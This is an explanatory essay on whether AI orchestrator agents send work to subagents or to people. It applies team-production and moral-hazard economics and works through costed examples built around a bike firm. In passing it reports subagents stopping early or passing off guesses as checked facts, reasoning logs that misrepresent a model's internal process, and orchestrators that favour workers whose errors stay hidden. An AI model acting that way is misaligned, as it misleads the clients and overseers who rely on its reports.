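# Why AI orchestrator agents might systematically route work away from human contributors

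## What an orchestrator does when it chooses between a person and another AI

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a job into tasks, assigns them to workers and combines the results. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) running inside software that lets it act, such as by searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The workers are usually other AI agents, called subagents, but they can also be people. An orchestrator could in principle assign either one a task such as phoning a supplier or reading a contract.

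It is unclear whether orchestrators will choose to give work to people. People take time to instruct, they may reply hours later, and an agent often cannot see their progress. An orchestrator that weighs these drawbacks might stop giving work to people, perhaps even when they would do it better.

Programmers already use systems in which one orchestrator directs several workers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a lead agent that assigns subtasks and gathers the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) cites a project in which sixteen copies of Claude together built a compiler of about 100,000 lines over roughly 2,000 sessions.

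Most figures on AI agents in business cover both agents that work alone and agents that work in teams. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40 percent of survey respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites usage data from the software company Databricks in which workflows with several agents grew by 327 percent in four months, though the growth rate alone doesn't show how many there were at the start.

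### One job from request to report

Suppose the owner of a small cargo bike manufacturer asks an orchestrator for a report on the Danish market. The report needs web research on rivals and prices, phone interviews with a few bicycle dealers, and a legal check on whether the bikes meet Danish road rules.

The orchestrator first splits the job into tasks and works out which depend on which. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a graph of dependent steps and identifies "bridge edges", links whose removal would leave the parts independent. These are the natural places to hand work over. In the bike report, the web research produces a list of dealers, and the phone calls start from that list. Little else connects the two tasks, so different workers can do them.

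A person's chances of getting work depend on how the orchestrator splits the job, before it assigns any tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent should delegate a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely, and should keep splitting any task whose outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check. It also proposes that the agent mark the tasks that need human judgement. But an orchestrator could turn "find out what dealers think" into "search for what dealers have published", so that phoning dealers never becomes a task. The orchestrator would never have turned a person down, and a count of assignments alone would miss the lost work.

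The orchestrator next assigns each task. The candidates for the phone calls might be a voice agent that speaks Danish and a freelance interviewer in Copenhagen. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) models this step formally. Its "Manager Agent" has a record of every worker's capabilities, current assignments, availability and cost rate, and it uses the same action to assign a task to a person or to an AI. Tomašev and colleagues consider central registries that could supply such records by listing agents, tools and people together, but they doubt that these would scale and prefer markets in which agents and people bid for tasks (markets where agents hire people are one version of this). The orchestrator can also do the task itself.

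If the orchestrator chooses a subagent, it assigns the work in a block of text. *Mosaic* (2026), which presents a method for training research agents, includes an example. A few lines state that a main agent created the subagent, limit it to the assigned task and specify the format of its answer. The main agent can launch up to three such subagents at once. The interviewer in Copenhagen would probably have questions, and would need a brief, a fee and a deadline.

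The orchestrator monitors work in progress. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, gives the main agent tools for listing and inspecting its subagents. To check on the interviewer, the orchestrator could send a message asking how many dealers have picked up, or look for new rows in a shared spreadsheet.

Then it checks the work it gets back. It can open the web pages that the research subagent cites and compare the prices. It can read a transcript of the calls, if one exists. The legal opinion is harder to check, because the orchestrator may not know enough law to spot a mistake. Masters and colleagues give the example of preparing a quarterly report for a client. One piece of work fails verification, and the Manager Agent halts the process to decide how to finish.

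Finally, the orchestrator combines the results. The main agent in *Mosaic* always writes the final answer itself. It treats the subagents' answers as evidence, and if they conflict, it can investigate with its own tools or send out another batch of tasks. For example, if the dealers quote prices well below those on the web, the orchestrator must either choose which prices to report or ask again. A subagent can take up the follow-up question at once, but the interviewer may have moved on to other work, and the answer may take another day.

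### Client, approver, contributor

A person can have any of three roles in this job. The client, here the owner of the bike firm, sets the goal and receives the report. An approver permits or blocks actions the agents propose, such as when the orchestrator asks to buy access to a trade database. A human contributor takes on a task and delivers the work, like the interviewer or a lawyer who writes the paragraph on road rules.

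The same person can have more than one role. If the owner phones a dealer she knows, she becomes a contributor to her own report. The lawyer is an approver if the orchestrator sends her a finished paragraph to accept or reject, and a contributor if she writes the paragraph. A reasonable test of whether someone is a contributor is whether the result contains anything they made.

An agent escalates when it hands a question or decision to a person or a stronger system. It may be asking for approval, as in "May I send this?", or for a contribution, such as the knowledge needed to answer "What margin do Danish dealers expect?"

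Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide the people around an agent differently. They separate the party that delegates authority to the agent, the operator who approves or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people affected by the results, who may have done neither. If a voice agent calls the dealers during opening hours, they belong to the last group, because they have an interest in how the orchestrator works but no part in choosing its workers.

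The worry that orchestrators route work away from people is about contributors, and a system can keep its human approvers while using no human contributors. Masters and colleagues favour moving from a "human-in-the-loop" arrangement, in which a person must step in at most critical decisions, to a "human-on-the-loop" one, in which the client keeps control of the goals and the Manager Agent runs the work from moment to moment. Their model includes human workers, but both arrangements would work equally well if all the workers were subagents.

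Firms can also require more human approval without giving people any more of the work. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that fewer surveyed firms than a month before allowed, or planned to allow, agents to change live software based on automated checks alone. A firm that tightens its rules this way needs more people to approve changes, but it may still have no person writing the software.

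### The costs of using a worker

The orchestrator pays a fee for the interviewer or a computing charge for the subagent. Using either worker adds further costs, and these differ between people and subagents at least as much as the price does.

Monitoring cost is the time and effort it takes to observe how a worker is doing the task. Monitoring a subagent can take as little as reading a log, while monitoring the interviewer takes a message, an interruption and a wait for the reply. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a worker's inputs and outputs and monitoring its internal reasoning. They note that full access to a person's internal reasoning is impossible, and that the nearest substitute is to ask for intentions and justifications. The subagent's advantage is smaller than it looks, because its log can mislead: a model's written reasoning does not always match what goes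 on inside the model.

Verification cost is the time, effort and money it takes to check whether the delivered result is right. The orchestrator can check a subagent's price table by opening the cited pages, but to check the interviewer's notes it might need a recording or a second call to one of the dealers. This cost often depends more on the task than on the worker. A legal opinion is about equally hard to check whether a lawyer or a subagent wrote it, and the orchestrator may have to pay an outside expert in both cases. The worker's reputation can still make a difference. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a delegator needs less monitoring and verification when it has good reason to trust the worker. A lawyer's long record may provide that reason, while a new agent has no such record.

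Coordination is the work of instructing a worker, waiting for the result and fitting it to the other workers' output. Subagents need it too. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, requires every subagent prompt to be self-contained, so the orchestrator must write out whatever background the subagent needs. It also advises the orchestrator to resume an existing subagent that already has the relevant context. A human interviewer who knows the bicycle trade may need less background than a new subagent, but the orchestrator has to agree on a time and a usable format for the notes, and then wait.

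Waiting is probably the part of coordination that weighs most against people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for agents' output at Anthropic. Hochstein (2026), commenting on their paper in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that the agents there spend more time waiting for human input than working. Those agents wait mainly for employees who direct them and review what they produce, so the example is evidence of the delay in reaching a person at all, but weaker evidence of the delay in hiring one for a task.

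How much a person delays a job also depends on who else is working on it. Suppose the subagents finish their parts of the bike report in fifteen minutes and the interviewer needs two days, so the report takes two days. A lawyer who works in parallel and answers within one day adds no delay. Replacing only the lawyer with a subagent therefore saves no time, but replacing the interviewer too cuts the job from two days to fifteen minutes. An orchestrator that estimates the delay for each task separately will either attribute a delay to the lawyer that she did not cause, or overlook how much time it could save by using only subagents.

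Tomašev and colleagues group several of these items under "delegation overhead": the cost of negotiation, contracting and verification, plus the computing cost of the delegator's own reasoning. For short, low-stakes tasks with predictable outcomes, this overhead can exceed the value of the task, so it makes sense to skip the elaborate procedure. Where a mistake would be serious, they argue, a person may be cheaper than an AI worker that needs rigorous monitoring. Given estimates of price, quality and all these costs, an orchestrator could send each task to whichever worker has the highest expected value net of cost, but inaccurate estimates could lead it to choose the wrong worker.

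### Why a person might get no work

Suppose the bike report arrives and no person has worked on it. Three explanations are possible, and the report will look the same under each.

An orchestrator may exclude people by default because its software offers no practical way to assign them work. In *ClawArena-Team*, an orchestrator that creates a subagent must choose a model type for it. The options cover models for text, images and several media, but do not include a person. *ClawArena-Team* is a benchmark, and the products firms buy may differ, but an investigator could check them for the same gap by reading the orchestrator's list of tools. The investigator would then add a practical way to assign work to people and see whether the orchestrator starts to use it. An email tool alone would not be enough. It could technically reach a lawyer, but an orchestrator with no list of lawyers, no budget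 and no way to pause until a reply comes could do little with it. Until the orchestrator has a practical way to assign work to people, its past assignments can't be used to infer whether it prefers AI.

In biased exclusion, the orchestrator can send work to people but misjudges the value of their work or the money and time it takes. Tomašev and colleagues say good delegation requires that trust in a worker match the worker's true capability, and that agents have good models of the people and AIs they delegate to. An investigator could test an orchestrator's models by giving the same tasks to people and to subagents, adding up everything each group's work involves, including delays and errors that surface later, and comparing the totals with the orchestrator's own estimates.

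A quicker test for bias keeps the offer identical and changes only the worker's label, from "human" to "AI". If the orchestrator's choice changes, the label made the difference, but that alone does not prove bias because the label can be informative. For example, an orchestrator that doesn't know a worker's speed may reasonably guess that a person will be slower. The test is convincing only if the offer states the worker's speed, price and accuracy, and the orchestrator has reason to believe the figures.

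In cost-based exclusion, the orchestrator can send work to people and judges that option correctly, but passes them over because they are the worse choice once money, delay, checking and everything else are counted. An investigator who counts the same things will reach the same decision. If the interviewer begins to answer within the hour, or supplies recordings that are easy to check, the orchestrator should send her some of the calls. If it still sends her none after she has become a better choice than the subagent overall, it is misjudging her.

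"All costs" also depends on whose costs count. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a delegator's goals might include preserving human skills. The bike firm isn't billed for the loss of those skills, so an orchestrator that serves the firm faithfully may leave it out. Exclusion can therefore be cost-based from the client's point of view and still be a poor outcome for everyone else.

In practice, the explanations can reinforce one another. A developer may leave out the human option because few customers seem likely to pay for it. The orchestrator then excludes people from every task by default, because of a cost estimate made once. An orchestrator that has never hired people also has no record of how they perform, so its estimates may stay poor long after it gains the option. An investigator therefore does best to check the available options first and the orchestrator's estimates next. The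 absence of human work in a report is evidence of what people really cost only if both are in order.

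## Team production theory applied to human and AI workers

Economists developed much of the theory of monitoring to explain why firms exist and how they pay their staff. The theory assumes a human boss and human workers, but parts of it also apply to an orchestrator that chooses between people and subagents. However, an orchestrator can measure software in ways that no boss could measure people, and it has no profits of its own to protect.

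### Joint output and the monitor

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, asked why people work under a boss when they could trade with one another. In their best-known example, two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh the load, but nobody can tell from the weight how much each man lifted. They called this team production, meaning work in which several people make one output and their individual contributions can't be determined from that output.

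It is hard to measure, or "meter", each man's contribution, so each has a reason to ease off. He enjoys all of the rest he takes, while both men share the loss of output. Economists call this shirking. It is a form of moral hazard, in which a worker can do less or worse than agreed because nobody observes what he does. Both men might be better off if neither shirked, but neither can bring that about alone.

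Alchian and Demsetz proposed a specialist, the monitor, who watches the team work, gives instructions and decides who stays. Because the monitor might shirk too, he or she keeps the residual, the money left after everyone else is paid, and so loses income whenever shirking goes unnoticed. In their account, the monitor of a small firm is its owner.

Team production theory was also a theory of the firm boundary, the line between what an organisation does itself and what it buys from outsiders. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that economists came to prefer explanations based on specialised assets and on the bargaining that follows a deal. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own explanation brings back the cost of measuring work, but doesn't assume that owners are better at watching workers. An orchestrator has difficulty measuring work whether or not that difficulty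 explains why firms exist.

### Two workers and one payment

When only the finished output is visible and nobody can watch the workers, no way of sharing the full proceeds among them will lead them to put in the efficient amount of effort, even though each has a stake in the result. Bengt Holmstrom proved this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof for any number of workers, and a case with two shows how it works.

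Two people write a market report together. Each hour of careful work by either of them adds $40 to what the client will pay. Effort gets more tiring as the day goes on. Working h hours costs a person the equivalent of 5h² dollars, so the first hour costs $5 and the fourth costs $35. The pair do best if each works four hours, because a fifth would cost $45 and add only $40. The report then sells for $320, and subtracting $80 for each person's effort leaves $160.

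If they split the payment equally, an extra hour by one worker still adds $40, but she receives only $20 of it. Her second hour costs her $15 and her third would cost $25, so she stops after two. Her colleague does the same. The report sells for $160, and each of them is $60 better off after subtracting the cost of her effort, compared with the $80 each could have gained.

An unequal split doesn't solve the problem, since the worker with the smaller share slacks more. More complex rules, including ones with fines or sudden jumps in pay, also fail because, as Border explains, nobody knows who slacked. At the efficient level of effort, a worker who lets the report's earnings fall by $1 saves about $1 worth of effort. To deter both workers, the rule must take at least $1 from each, or $2 in all. But if the workers share exactly what the report earns, they lose only $1 between them when it earns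 $1 less.

The solution is to let someone outside the team keep part of the money. The client could promise each worker $100 if the report reaches the $320 standard and nothing if it doesn't. Four hours of effort cost a worker $80, so each gains $20 by doing them. The client pays $200 for a report worth $320, and nobody has to monitor the workers' effort.

This contract has weaknesses. A worker who expects her colleague to do nothing will do nothing either, because she would have to put in all eight hours herself, at an effort cost of $320. The client also has a motive to call a decent report slightly substandard and keep it without paying. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that the remedy doesn't generally work for workers who dislike risk. A freelance interviewer who depends on her fee might well refuse a job if she could lose the whole fee through a mistake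 by a stranger or a subagent.

Better records offer another solution. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* found that workers can share the full proceeds and still work efficiently if their output has enough separate measurable dimensions. For two workers who each choose only how hard to work, the condition requires at least three dimensions, and it requires more if workers can vary their work in more ways. An orchestrator with timestamps, sources and call transcripts is closer to meeting the condition than a client who sees one finished report.

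### Paying for what can be measured

Measuring more of the work can also make the work worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests don't capture. Both could be right, because a bonus affects what workers focus on as well as how hard they try.

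In the simplest case of their model, a worker has several tasks that don't compete for effort, and the best bonus rate for each task is B / (1 + rCσ²). B is the value to the employer of a little more effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as the worker does more, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The bonus should be smaller when measurement is noisier. If the tasks compete for the same hours, the bonus for one task should also shrink as the others become harder to measure, even if the employer can measure the first perfectly.

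Their clearest example is a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can see whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. On a fixed fee, the contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are split between speed and detail, so the owner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to spend all of those hours on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

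In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) gives the American bank Wells Fargo as a case of powerful but misaligned pay, where some managers sold phony accounts to raise their bonuses. The bike firm's interviewer would have a milder version of the same temptation. An orchestrator can easily count completed calls, but much of their value comes from follow-up questions that a hurried interviewer would skip. If it pays per call, it will get more calls of lower quality. A flat fee for an afternoon's work is probably better, but then the orchestrator has to accept some work that it can't measure.

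For work that can't be measured, Holmstrom and Milgrom have the employer switch to a flat fee. Tomašev and colleagues' rule of delegating only what the agent can verify precisely would exclude that option.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer with two workers should give one of them the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the workers are identical. An orchestrator could apply this by sending price collection to one worker and conversations with dealers to another. But since the model's workers are identical, the result can't show whether a person or a subagent should get the hard-to-measure job.

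Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own sales staff while others used independent representatives. The best predictor that a company employed its own staff was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. If the pattern holds more widely, the human work that is hardest to measure tends to go to employees on a wage. An orchestrator that can hire only freelancers by the task cannot use this arrangement, and it may use fewer people for that reason alone.

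### When the monitor is an AI

Alchian and Demsetz's argument depends on joint output, which an orchestrator can often avoid. If it splits the bike report at a natural break, the price table and the interview notes arrive separately and it can judge each on its own. This becomes harder when contributions mix. If a dealer's remark in an interview leads the research subagent to correct a price, the table is partly the interviewer's work, but nobody could tell that from the table.

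A subagent's log helps in such cases because it lists every search, file and draft. The orchestrator can also run the job again without one subagent and see how much worse the report gets, which a foreman on a loading dock could never do. This takes several runs, because a language model's output varies between runs, but it measures the subagent's contribution directly. The orchestrator can't measure the human interviewer's contribution this way, because the afternoon of interviews can't be rerun and the dealers wouldn't want to take the same call twice.

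Copying also makes testing cheaper. Suppose a subagent succeeds 80 percent of the time on one kind of task. A thousand test runs at $3 each would cost $3,000 and estimate that rate with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The estimate would apply to every copy with the same model, instructions and tools. Estimating a lawyer's 95 percent success rate as precisely would take about 300 jobs, and the result would apply only to her. After a more realistic 20 jobs, the standard error is about 5 points. So even an unbiased orchestrator will usually know less about the people it could hire than about its subagents. If it prefers workers it is sure about, it may pass over people who are better.

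This uniformity is also a drawback when copies check each other's work. If one copy has a mistaken belief about Danish road rules, the others probably share it, so a second copy may approve the mistake, whereas two lawyers with different training are more likely to disagree.

People fit the original theory of shirking more closely than AI workers do. They differ from one another, they tire, and they have private aims, such as finishing early or keeping a useful contact for themselves. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people work willingly up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. An orchestrator that counts every unobserved hour as wasted will overestimate the cost of using people, and excluding them on that basis would be biased.

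An AI monitor also lowers the cost of monitoring people. It can read the transcript of every call within minutes, which no human manager would have time to do. In theory, firms could then use either more outside workers or fewer. Trucking firms faced a similar choice when on-board computers arrived.

The last step of Alchian and Demsetz's argument applies least well to an AI orchestrator. Their monitor works hard because the monitor keeps the residual, whereas an orchestrator's profit goes to the client. The orchestrator acts on its training and instructions. If these reward finished reports and do little to discourage hidden errors, it may choose whichever worker is easiest to manage. The company that sells the orchestrator could also have a stake. If it charges by the token, the unit of text that language models read and write, it earns more when subagents do the work and nothing when the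 interviewer does.

### What a subagent can hide

Subagents can also take hidden actions, especially if the orchestrator buys their work from someone else. A subagent that runs inside the orchestrator's own software gains nothing by saving effort, though it may still stop early or present a guess as a checked fact. The business that runs an outside agent pays for its computing and can cut costs where the buyer can't see.

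Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model this kind of purchase. The buyer offers the agent a share α of the result's value. The agent then chooses between a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one, and sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may produce while it works on the answer. The buyer sees the quality of the result but not the agent's choices.

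Quality is q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), where x is the number of tokens spent, M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it gets there. Each extra token therefore helps less than the one before. The agent earns αq, where α is its share, and pays c per token, so its net payoff is αq − cx. A model isn't worth running if the agent's share is below c/(Mk). In the usual case, the weak model becomes worthwhile at a lower share than the strong one. As the share rises, the agent spends more tokens on the weak model, until at a certain share it switches to the strong one.

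Sreenivas and Larson fitted the theoretical model to pairs of small open models on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. In one pair from Meta's Llama family, the weak model could reach about 50 percent on the mathematics problems and the strong one 82 percent. The researchers set the strong model's token price four times higher. The theory predicted the jump at a share of 37 percent. When a learning algorithm searched for the most profitable choices by trial and error, the jump occurred at 41 percent.

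A buyer who offers less gets the weak model, and the fitted values imply that this leaves the buyer worse off. At the 37 percent share, accuracy is about 70 percent and the buyer keeps almost two-thirds of the value. The best contract for the weak model gives the buyer a larger share, but of answers that are only about 43 percent accurate. This analysis assumes the buyer can measure accuracy perfectly, and an orchestrator that can't may never find out how accurate the answers are.

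Hidden choices of this kind weaken the argument from copies. If an agent's owner switches to a cheaper model or halves the token budget after a thousand test runs, the test results no longer apply, and a log the owner supplies may not record the change.

Sreenivas and Larson's model also includes a cost that resembles briefing a person. Some models must spend tokens on reasoning before they have any chance of a correct answer. One DeepSeek model could reach 75 percent on the mathematics problems, against 50 percent for the small Llama model, but it needed about 980 tokens before it got anything right, while the Llama model needed about 130. At a price per token one and a half times as high, the agent wouldn't choose the DeepSeek model even if the agent could keep the full value of the result. The better worker was too expensive to start up, as in cost-based exclusion. A lawyer who needs an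 hour of background before giving a ten-minute answer is in much the same position.

Most of the analysis assumes that checking the result is free. In an appendix, Sreenivas and Larson add a fixed checking cost, which the buyer pays every time. This cost doesn't change the best contract unless it is so high that the buyer is better off not delegating. They also note that if some models' work costs more to check, buyers might favour models whose work costs less to check. They consider only AI models, but the same reasoning would favour a subagent whose price table has links over an interviewer whose notes don't.

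They also replaced the learning algorithm with three larger language models, which they gave the token prices and the results of the last twenty rounds. All three moved towards the strong model as the share rose, but they used fewer tokens than was optimal, and two chose the expensive model too often at low shares. So language models can misallocate work even with prices and past results, and they don't always err in favour of the cheaper worker.

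A team's output becomes harder to measure as the team grows. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), a designer decides how many AI agents to use and how strongly to reward them based on one noisy measure of the whole team's output. The noise grows faster than the team. The best team size falls when measurement is noisier, when the agents' effort is more costly, or when a supervising agent is more expensive to run. For example, if the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team's size, quadrupling its underlying level halves the best team size.

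Ray also finds that if the noise grows as a fixed power of team size, the best reward per agent doesn't change, and the designer adjusts only the number of agents. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reached a related conclusion about human teams, that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output.

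Ray's result suggests that replacing people with AI wouldn't remove the limits that monitoring puts on a team. It is weaker evidence about whether a team would drop its human members, because the agents in the main model are identical and none of them is a person. Ray also assumes that the agents dislike risk, since a low payoff might exhaust an agent's computing budget and shut it down, but most subagents today have no budget of their own.

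### Who gets a $100 task

A simple calculation shows how these costs decide who gets a task. Suppose the bike firm's orchestrator needs the paragraph on Danish road rules, and a correct paragraph is worth $100. A subagent gets it right 80 percent of the time at a total cost of $3. A lawyer gets it right 95 percent of the time at a total cost of $44, which covers her fee, the briefing, the checking and the delay. (The numbers are invented, and a real lawyer would probably cost more.)

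If a wrong paragraph has no value but does no harm, the subagent's average net value is $80 − $3 = $77 and the lawyer's is $95 − $44 = $51. The subagent is the better choice even though the lawyer is better at the task. The lawyer would be the better choice only if her total cost fell below $18. If briefing, checking and delay make up $20 of the $44, the subagent would still be the better choice even if she worked for free.

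But a wrong paragraph may do further damage, such as leading the firm to ship bikes that it then has to recall. Let L be the extra loss from a mistake that nobody notices in time. The subagent is now worth 77 − 0.20L and the lawyer 51 − 0.05L, so the lawyer is worth more when 0.15L is more than 26, or when L is above about $173. L may be close to zero for a typing error in a price table, but it could be many thousands of dollars for a recall.

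Now suppose someone catches every failure before it does harm, and the worker can try again without further delay. The subagent needs 1/0.80 = 1.25 attempts on average, so a correct paragraph costs $3.75 and leaves about $96. The lawyer needs about 1.05 attempts, which cost about $46 and leave about $54. The subagent is again the better choice, however large L is, because the loss never occurs.

| Situation | Subagent's net value | Lawyer's net value |
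|---|---|---|
| No extra loss from failure | $77 | $51 |
| An undetected failure costs $100 more | $57 | $46 |
| An undetected failure costs $300 more | $17 | $36 |
| Every failure detected, retries without delay | $96 | $54 |

Most real checks catch some failures and miss others. If a check catches half of each worker's failures, and the worker tries again after each one caught, the lawyer is the better choice only when L is above about $389. If it catches nine in ten, the threshold rises to about $2,100. The choice therefore depends on how many errors the checks catch, as well as on wages. As checks improve, people could lose tasks even if subagents make as many mistakes as before.

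The calculation with retries assumes that a subagent's second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first. That is doubtful if the first attempt failed because the model lacks some knowledge, since every copy would lack it too. In the extreme case where retries never help, the orchestrator does best to try the subagent first and pass the detected failures to the lawyer. If she still succeeds 95 percent of the time, this is worth 77 + 0.20 × 51, or about $87 per task. She gets a fifth of the work, and calling her is worthwhile as long as she solves more than 44 percent of the cases the subagent fails.

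All of this requires the orchestrator to have accurate numbers. If it estimates the lawyer's success rate at 90 percent instead of the true 95 percent, it won't hire her for an unchecked task until L exceeds $310. When L is between $173 and $310, she is the better choice, but the orchestrator passes her over. This biased exclusion comes from an error of five percentage points, which is about the standard error of an estimate based on twenty jobs.

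## Economic models that predict exclusion or a lasting human role

An orchestrator choosing who writes a single $100 paragraph takes prices and abilities as given. Economists have modelled what happens across many tasks and many years, as AI gets cheaper and firms respond. Some of these models predict that very little work will be left for people, while others predict that people will keep a role indefinitely. Much of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about the supply of computing power and the cost of checking work.

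### Small changes and sudden switches

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. She chooses d, the share of tasks she hands over, and s, how hard she checks. Her expected cost per task is

(1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w].

C_w is the cost of doing the task herself, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The last term covers the tasks she has to redo because the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − p_a, and she catches the failure, which she does with probability φ(s). She weighs this cost against the chance of success.

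In one numerical example, turning a failure into a success is worth 14 units to a person who succeeds 75 percent of the time. The AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and is free to run. If she can't spot the AI's errors, her 10-point advantage in accuracy is worth 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units of effort per task. When a task takes 1.3 units of effort, she does every task herself. When it takes 1.5, she hands over every task, and the success rate drops from 75 to 65 percent. She doesn't split the tasks in either case because her payoff changes linearly with the share she hands over, so if handing over one task raises her payoff, handing over all of them raises it the most.

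Getting better at spotting errors can also make a worker switch from doing everything herself to handing everything to the AI and checking it. At an effort cost of 1.2, she switches once her skill passes a threshold. At that point she catches only about a quarter of the AI's errors, and the success rate falls to about 71.5 percent. She is no worse off, because she saves effort, but her employer is worse off because it cares more about accuracy.

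A better AI can also lead to worse results. If its success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, the effort cost above which a worker switches to it falls from 1.4 to 0.7. A worker with an effort cost of 1 who can't spot errors then starts to use the AI, and her results get worse.

Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with help. This fits the model's trade-off between accuracy and time, although a difference of two cases is weak evidence.

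In this model a person delegates to an AI, whereas an orchestrator is an AI deciding whether to delegate to a person. Its own work is cheap, while a person charges a fee and needs a brief. With the same stakes and no checking, it would hire someone 10 percentage points more accurate only if hiring her cost at most 1.4 units more than doing the work itself, a threshold like the one in the $100 example. The worker in the model redoes failed work, but an orchestrator can't always do that. If an interview goes badly, it may have to hire somebody again.

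If all tasks of one kind have the same costs, the orchestrator should send either all of them to people or none. The human share of that work could hold steady for years while agents improve, then fall to zero after one price cut. Human delegators differ in skill, so they would switch to agents at different times, but thousands of firms that use the same orchestrator might switch with the same software update.

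This sudden switch depends on the assumption that each additional task costs the same to delegate. Huang and colleagues show that if each additional task costs more, the worker may delegate only some of them. That is probably the more realistic case for hiring people, since a good interviewer has limited time and the next interviewer may be worse or more expensive.

### Cheap execution and costly checks

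Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking to become the scarce part of work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so doubling computing power halves the cost. The cost of checking the result is wt/S, where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the result is known to be right or wrong, and S is the expert's experience. More computing power doesn't lower this cost unless an AI does the checking.

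A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than a person's wage, and it can check the result if verification fits its budget. These two conditions sort all tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from the bike firm.

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": a table of rivals' prices | "Runaway risk": a five-year sales forecast |
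| **Costly to automate** | "Human artisan": repairing a demonstration bike | "Pure tacit": winning a dealer's trust over several years |

People keep the work in the lower row, and tasks move up out of it as computing gets cheaper. Being hard to check does little to keep a task with people, because the bike firm would still have to wait five years to find out whether a person's sales forecast was right.

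Firms may use agents for such work without any check, even when they know the risk. Suppose an expert review costs $400 and would catch a mistake that occurs one time in ten. The mistake costs the firm $1,000 and its customers $9,000. The review would save them $1,000 in total on average, but only $100 of that would go to the firm, so the firm skips it. Catalini and colleagues call the harm that builds up in this way a "Trojan Horse" externality. The harm shrinks if the law makes firms bear more of the loss. Under Tomašev and colleagues' rule, an agent should delegate only what it can verify. This would rule out such deployment, but a firm that followed the rule could lose business to rivals that didn't.

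In the model, agents and people are interchangeable in work that firms can measure, while that work and human oversight are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. If the two have equal weight and agents quadruple the amount of verified work, an extra hour of human oversight adds twice as much as before, and an extra hour of human execution adds half as much. The model therefore predicts that fewer people will do the work and that the people who check it will become more valuable.

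Those checkers approve work rather than contribute to it. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to spend the most on expert checks where failure is expensive for the firm itself, as in health care and finance. Even there, experts would have to check only samples, because their time can't grow as fast as the agents' output.

The checking jobs may not last either. Each correction an expert makes can become training data for the next model, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". Firms will also be tempted to have a second AI do the checking, which gets cheaper as computing power does. Catalini and colleagues expect such checks to miss the errors that both AIs share, and human verifiers are valuable in their model only because of this. If AI checks become independent and accurate enough, people lose that work too. Some fields are already close to this point. In mathematics,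 for example, a computer can check a proof that nobody fully understands.

### Junior work and the supply of experts

Experts learn partly by doing the routine work that agents now take over. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting gap in training the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, a profession gains experience from the time its members spend on routine work and simulated practice, and loses a fixed share of it each year.

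If members spend half their time on routine work and a tenth of their experience fades each year, their experience settles at 0.5/0.1 = 5 units. If agents take over enough work to cut routine work to a fifth of members' time, experience settles at 2 units, and each check costs two and a half times as much at the same wage. Simulated practice could close the gap, but it would have to take up 30 percent of everyone's time. Catalini and colleagues also acknowledge that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, agents can learn the task too.

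As with other lost skills, the orchestrator's client doesn't pay for this. Ten years later, another firm may bear the cost of having one fewer experienced lawyer.

Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work. Employment held steady or grew where AI assists judgement. This supports the claim that entry-level work is shrinking, but it will take years to find out whether a shortage of experts follows.

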